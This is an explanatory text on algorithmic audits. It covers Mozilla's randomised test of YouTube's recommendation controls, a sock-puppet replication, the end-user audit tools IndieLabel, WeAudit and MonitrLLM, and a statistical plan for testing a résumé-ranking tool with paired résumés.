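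Participants installed a browser extension that randomly assigned everyone who opted in to one of six groups, with equal probability. In five groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube, which looked the same in each group but did different things. The sixth group had no button.

| Arm | What pressing the button did | Bad recommendations | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
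| Placebo | Nothing | 39% | – |
| Don't recommend channel | Told YouTube not to recommend the channel | 22% | 43% |
| Remove from history | Deleted the video from the person's watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Dislike | Sent a "dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| Not interested | Sent a "not interested" message | 35% | 11% |
| No button | – | Not measured | – |

The shares prevented come from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, and the underlying rates come from Tubefilter (2022). A bad recommendation is one too similar to a video the person had already rejected by pressing the button. The share prevented is the drop from the placebo rate, divided by the placebo rate. Small mismatches between the columns are due to rounding. The 39% is a share of the recommendations Mozilla compared, although Tubefilter describes it as a share of participants.

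Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,838 people opted in. Mozilla removed 116 whose behaviour looked like that of bots, scripts or "very unusual people", which left 22,722. Only 6,147 of these rejected at least one video, and together they rejected 30,314, or about five each. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards, which produced about 163 million pairs that it could analyse. Twenty-four research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs, and a machine-learning model estimated it for the rest.

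Counting pairs of rejected and recommended videos gives heavy users more weight. Someone who rejects ten videos and then sees 1,000 recommendations contributes 10,000 pairs, while someone who rejects one and sees 100 contributes 100. Mozilla also tried averaging over rejected videos and over people, and found no meaningful difference in the results.

The placebo arm was essential because recommendations change even when nobody presses a working button. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that bad recommendations became less common over time after a rejection. Without a placebo, Mozilla could have attributed this decline to YouTube's controls.

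### Why the result applies to the volunteers

Mozilla assigned the signals at random, so a difference between an arm and the placebo arm that is too large to be due to chance must come from the signal. Most people never pressed the button, but that doesn't affect this conclusion, because the button looked the same in all five arms and the signal it sent could not have influenced anyone's decision to press it for the first time.

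Randomisation does not make the volunteers resemble other YouTube users. Suppose a control prevents 50% of bad recommendations for light viewers and 10% for heavy viewers, and that without it the average light viewer and the average heavy viewer would get the same number. If 80% of the volunteers are heavy viewers, the control prevents 18% of bad recommendations among volunteers, and the experiment can measure this correctly. But if only 20% of all users are heavy viewers, the control would prevent 42% across all users. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube in a desktop browser and cared enough about its recommendations to install an extension, so the control's effect on them could easily differ from its effect on a teenager using a phone.

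Participants could also press YouTube's own buttons in every arm, including the placebo arm, which would have made the arms more alike and the buttons seem less effective. According to Mozilla's notes, the extension sent a "dislike" when it could not send a "not interested" or "don't recommend channel" message or delete a video from the history. The figures for those three arms therefore reflect a mixture of signals, which may partly explain why "not interested" and "dislike" had such similar results.

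How Mozilla chose pairs for the assistants may matter more. Most recommendations have nothing to do with the rejected video, and the model estimated the true rate of bad recommendations in the placebo arm at only about 2.3%. Mozilla therefore used an early version of the model to select pairs for the assistants to judge, and the published comparison covers only "high-risk" pairs. Mozilla acknowledges that the rates don't represent all recommendations, but says the comparisons between arms are still valid.

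Mozilla's percentages are valid only if the controls don't change the number of high-risk pairs. Suppose that out of every 10,000 recommendations in the placebo arm, 500 look high-risk and 200 of those are bad. In another arm, 250 look high-risk and 100 of those are bad. The control has halved the number of bad recommendations, yet the rate among high-risk pairs is 40% in both arms. The percentages could therefore understate how well the controls work. Another of Mozilla's findings is consistent with this. In the placebo arm, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the "don't recommend channel" arm. That is a fall of roughly three quarters, though it covers only recommendations from the rejected channel, which this control is specifically meant to stop.

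The sixth arm tested whether an easier button would lead people to give more feedback. Participants who saw Mozilla's button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those who had only YouTube's own controls. People varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla kept only people who had given feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates fell to 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference became significant. But the button may have pushed some people over the limit, so this exclusion could have removed different kinds of people from the two groups. Basing the limit on people's behaviour before they installed the extension would have been safer.

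### YouTube's objection

A YouTube spokesperson told The Verge, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, that "our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. The spokesperson also said that Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work.

The objection raises a fair question about what counts as a failure, though it doesn't undermine the comparison between arms. One of Mozilla's examples of a bad recommendation pairs a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau with another clip from the same presenter about transgender people. A viewer who rejects the first might want to avoid the presenter, the channel, Canadian politics or just that clip. The assistants judged whether two videos were similar, which is easier to establish than whether the viewer would have wanted the second one. Mozilla could have made better use of having real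 participants by asking a sample of them about later recommendations.

YouTube's argument is weaker for "don't recommend channel", which sounds like an instruction to leave a channel out. Mozilla found that recommendations from rejected channels continued at a low rate, even within a week. Some participants may have returned to a rejected channel through search, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

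### The same buttons with simulated users

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same controls with sock puppets and got a very different result for one of them. In August 2022 they ran 140 automated accounts, one of which failed. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as the political right or criticism of religion, and then tried to get rid of that topic by repeating a single strategy 40 times.

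"Not interested" worked best, cutting homepage recommendations on the topic by 88%. In Mozilla's experiment, it had prevented 11%. Deleting videos from the watch history cut homepage recommendations on the topic by 77%, "don't recommend channel" by 49%, and disliking recommended videos by 30%. In the accounts that only refreshed the page, recommendations on the topic rose by 32%. None of the strategies significantly affected the recommendations shown beside a video while it plays.

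These percentages are based on a small number of recommendations. Each combination of topic and strategy had five accounts, and the researchers recorded ten homepage recommendations from each. For "not interested", the number on the unwanted topic fell from 57 out of 200 to 7. That drop is still far too large for chance to explain the gap between 88% and 11%.

Several differences between the studies are better explanations for Mozilla's lower figure. The sock puppets kept pressing the button whenever the topic appeared, whereas Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each. The sock puppets also stopped watching the topic, while a person might reject one horror clip and watch another the next evening. Mozilla included recommendations beside videos, where both studies found the controls less effective. Its substitute "dislikes" and its focus on high-risk pairs could also have lowered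 its figure. Researchers could test how much repetition matters by running sock puppets that press the button only five times, then others that also continue to watch videos on the topic occasionally.

The sock puppet results are probably the better guide for someone determined to remove a topic from their homepage, while Mozilla's result better reflects what happens when people use the buttons in their usual way. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American YouTube users. Those who had used the buttons rated "don't recommend channel" as the most effective, at 4.10 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for "not interested", which agrees better with Mozilla's ranking. The survey also found that 44% of respondents had not known the "not interested" button existed.

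### Tools for communities' own questions

Some hybrid audits randomise volunteers to help answer someone else's question, while others give people software to investigate their own questions, much as the Uber audit gave the drivers' organisation a tool for processing its members' files.

IndieLabel, which Lam and colleagues built for their 2022 study of end-user audits, lets people examine Perspective API, a widely used system that scores how toxic a comment is. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how it works:

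1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The set covers the whole range, with extra comments near the borderline.
2. In about 30 seconds, the software trains a model that predicts how this person would rate a much larger collection of comments.
3. The user picks a topic or creates one from a list of words, and the software shows where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings.
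4. The user selects examples, writes notes on why the scores are wrong, and produces a report for the developer.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. With the software, a person who has read 20 comments can make a claim about how the system treats a whole topic, rather than complain only about those 20 comments.

Lam's team tested IndieLabel with 17 people who had no technical background. The participants found kinds of problems that experts had already reported, as well as new ones. For example, Perspective gave high toxicity scores to comments that merely discussed race or sexual assault, and to slurs that minorities had reclaimed. Participants also disagreed with each other. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer was insulting someone, while others objected to any use of it.

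The results depend on how well the software predicts each person's opinions. If it gets 100 out of 1,000 comments wrong, it could show 100 disagreements even where the user and Perspective agree about everything. Users should therefore rate a sample of the disagreements themselves before they report a pattern. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance has since helped to put a version online for anyone to try, as Lam, Pan and colleagues describe in *Anyone Can Audit!*

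WeAudit does a similar job for generative AI, and its designers developed it with ordinary users and people who work on AI products. Users try prompts on an image generator, compare the pictures from different prompts side by side, look at and discuss what other people have found, and then fill in a structured report. The designers tested it with users over three weeks and interviewed practitioners about the results. It helped users notice possible harms and describe them in a way that practitioners could act on. A useful further test would compare WeAudit with a plain report form, because people who spend three weeks looking for harms may get better at it with any tool.

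*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* adds AI agents to this kind of workflow. One agent suggests situations to test, another points out possible failures in the answers, and a third drafts the user's report. A fourth combines reports from many users into a dashboard for practitioners, who decide which findings need attention. This could save volunteers tedious work. But if the first agent suggests most of the tests, the audit may lose the unexpected ideas that were the reason for involving users. Organisers could ask people to try their own ideas before they see any suggestions, and record where each idea came from.

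MonitrLLM collects reports on ordinary use of ChatGPT. Users of its browser extension describe their aim and the outcome, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and paste in a link to the conversation. The software fetches the full conversation and stores it with these answers. Users can delete a report at any time.

In a two-week trial, 26 students sent 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them. Students gave an average rating of 4.19, but about 23% of the conversations had failed by the students' own account. One student rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 and called it "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". A company that looked only at ratings would have counted that conversation as a success.

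Among conversations with follow-up questions, 30% failed, compared with 12% of those with a single question. The researchers take long conversations as a sign of difficulty, which fits students' accounts of having to correct a chatbot that had misunderstood them. But harder tasks would also lead to more questions and more failures. The researchers asked students to report conversations worth reflecting on, so the 23% failure rate among those reports is not a rate for student use in general. It also leaves out mistakes that students didn't notice.

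The researchers who designed MonitrLLM call it community-centred, but they wrote the form and chose the categories of failure. They acknowledge this and recommend that future communities decide what to measure before data collection begins. The software makes that fairly easy, since a group can change the questions without rebuilding the rest. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* goes further by having educators in Hawai'i help design the auditing tools. It notes that earlier work paid less attention to tools for particular communities and the harms they experience.

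### Planning an audit of a résumé-ranking tool

Volunteers' reports can lead to a proper test. Suppose an association of job seekers invites reports about a tool that ranks résumés for employers, and receives 600. Members and researchers sort them into 12 suspected problems. They suspect, for example, that the tool ranks people lower for having taken time off to care for a child, having a foreign degree, or using a two-column résumé.

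According to Stanford HAI, the approach behind IndieLabel could also work for a company's system for rating job applicants. People can judge a comment by reading it, but applicants can't easily judge their ratings because they rarely know who else applied or what the employer needs. Researchers can avoid this problem by using paired résumés, which don't require anyone to decide the correct rank. They write two résumés that differ only in the suspected feature, such as a two-year gap for childcare, and record which one the tool ranks higher.

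Auditors should write many different pairs of résumés for each problem, covering several occupations, because they would learn little more from 60 copies of the same pair than from one. If the tool compares applicants with each other, each pair needs a realistic set of competing résumés. Job seekers can check that the résumés are believable and that nothing else has changed by accident. For example, adding a childcare gap might also shorten the applicant's experience, which an employer could have a legitimate reason to care about.

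If the feature makes no difference, each member of a pair is equally likely to get the higher score when the tool scores them differently. Pairs with equal scores don't count. With 12 problems to test, the researchers apply the Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by 12 to get a significance threshold of about 0.0042 for each test.

Suppose the tool ranks 60 of the childcare pairs differently. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in either direction.

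| Split | Probability by chance | Below 0.42%? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 20 | 1.3% | No |
| 41 to 19 | 0.62% | No |
| 42 to 18 | 0.27% | Yes |

A 40 to 20 split would have passed if childcare gaps had been the only problem tested. Testing 12 problems at once requires a stricter limit, so the association has a reason to drop weak suspicions before the tests start. With five problems, the limit would be 1%, and a 41 to 19 split would pass.

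A tool may still be biased even if the test doesn't confirm it. If the tool really favors the résumé without a gap in 70% of pairs, a test with 60 pairs will detect this only slightly more than half the time, while a test with 100 pairs will detect it about 88% of the time. The researchers should consider this when choosing the number of pairs, and report a failed test as "not confirmed" rather than "no bias".

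Passing the test doesn't show how much the problem matters. Moving from 11th place to 12th makes no difference to an applicant if the employer interviews only ten people, so the researchers should also count the pairs in which one résumé made the shortlist and the other didn't. They would need employers' records to estimate how many real applicants lose an interview.

### Why the reports can't serve as the test

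Testing the 12 problems requires hundreds of new résumés, even though 600 reports of real cases are available, because the organisers found the problems by looking for patterns in those reports. Any large set of reports contains patterns that arose by chance. Suppose the organisers compared 240 features, from fonts to hobbies, and none of them affected the ranking. At the 5% level, about 12 would still look statistically significant. Testing those 12 on the same reports would find the same coincidences again. Dividing 0.05 by 12 wouldn't help, because the organisers had made 240 comparisons.

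The researchers could avoid testing a pattern on the same reports that suggested it by looking for patterns in 300 of the reports and testing them on the other 300. But the second half would have the same selection bias as the first, for instance if parents were more likely to hear about the audit. New pairs of résumés avoid both problems, because the researchers create them without knowing how the tool will rank them, and the two résumés in each pair are the same except for the trait being tested.

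The original reports are still useful after the tests. If the tool marks down résumés with childcare gaps, a parent's account of 40 rejections can help an employer or a journalist understand what the result means. With the parent's permission, researchers can also run that parent's résumé through the tool again without the gap. This would be evidence about one case, so they should keep it out of the count of 60.

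### Who decides what to test and publish

In this example, job seekers should decide which problems go forward, because they bear the consequences. Researchers can advise on what can be tested, but if they choose alone they will be tempted to pick the problems that are easiest to measure. The choice also shouldn't depend only on the number of reports, because three blind applicants may have found a more serious fault than 90 people who dislike how the tool treats two-column layouts.

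The association and the researchers could agree on these rules before anyone runs a test:

| Decision | Who makes it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which problems to test | A committee of job seekers, with advice from researchers | Publish the full list, with reasons for leaving any out |
| How to write the pairs | Researchers, after job seekers check them | Finish all the pairs before testing the first |
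| What counts as confirmed | Researchers, who explain the limit to the committee | Fix the limit and the number of pairs in advance |
| What to publish | Committee and researchers together | Publish every result, including failed tests |
| How to use the results | The association | Make no claim that goes beyond the published results |

The committee has to choose the problems before it sees any results from the paired tests. If it tested 12 problems, dropped the seven with the weakest results and then applied the looser limit for five, the risk of a false alarm would be higher than the committee claimed.

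The partners are most likely to disagree about publication. The association may not want to announce that the tool treated foreign degrees fairly. Researchers may want to withhold all results until a journal accepts their paper, while members are still applying for jobs. The partners can settle both disputes in advance by fixing a publication date. Job seekers should still be able to remove details that could identify them to an employer. The company could see the results before that date, as in Gender Shades.
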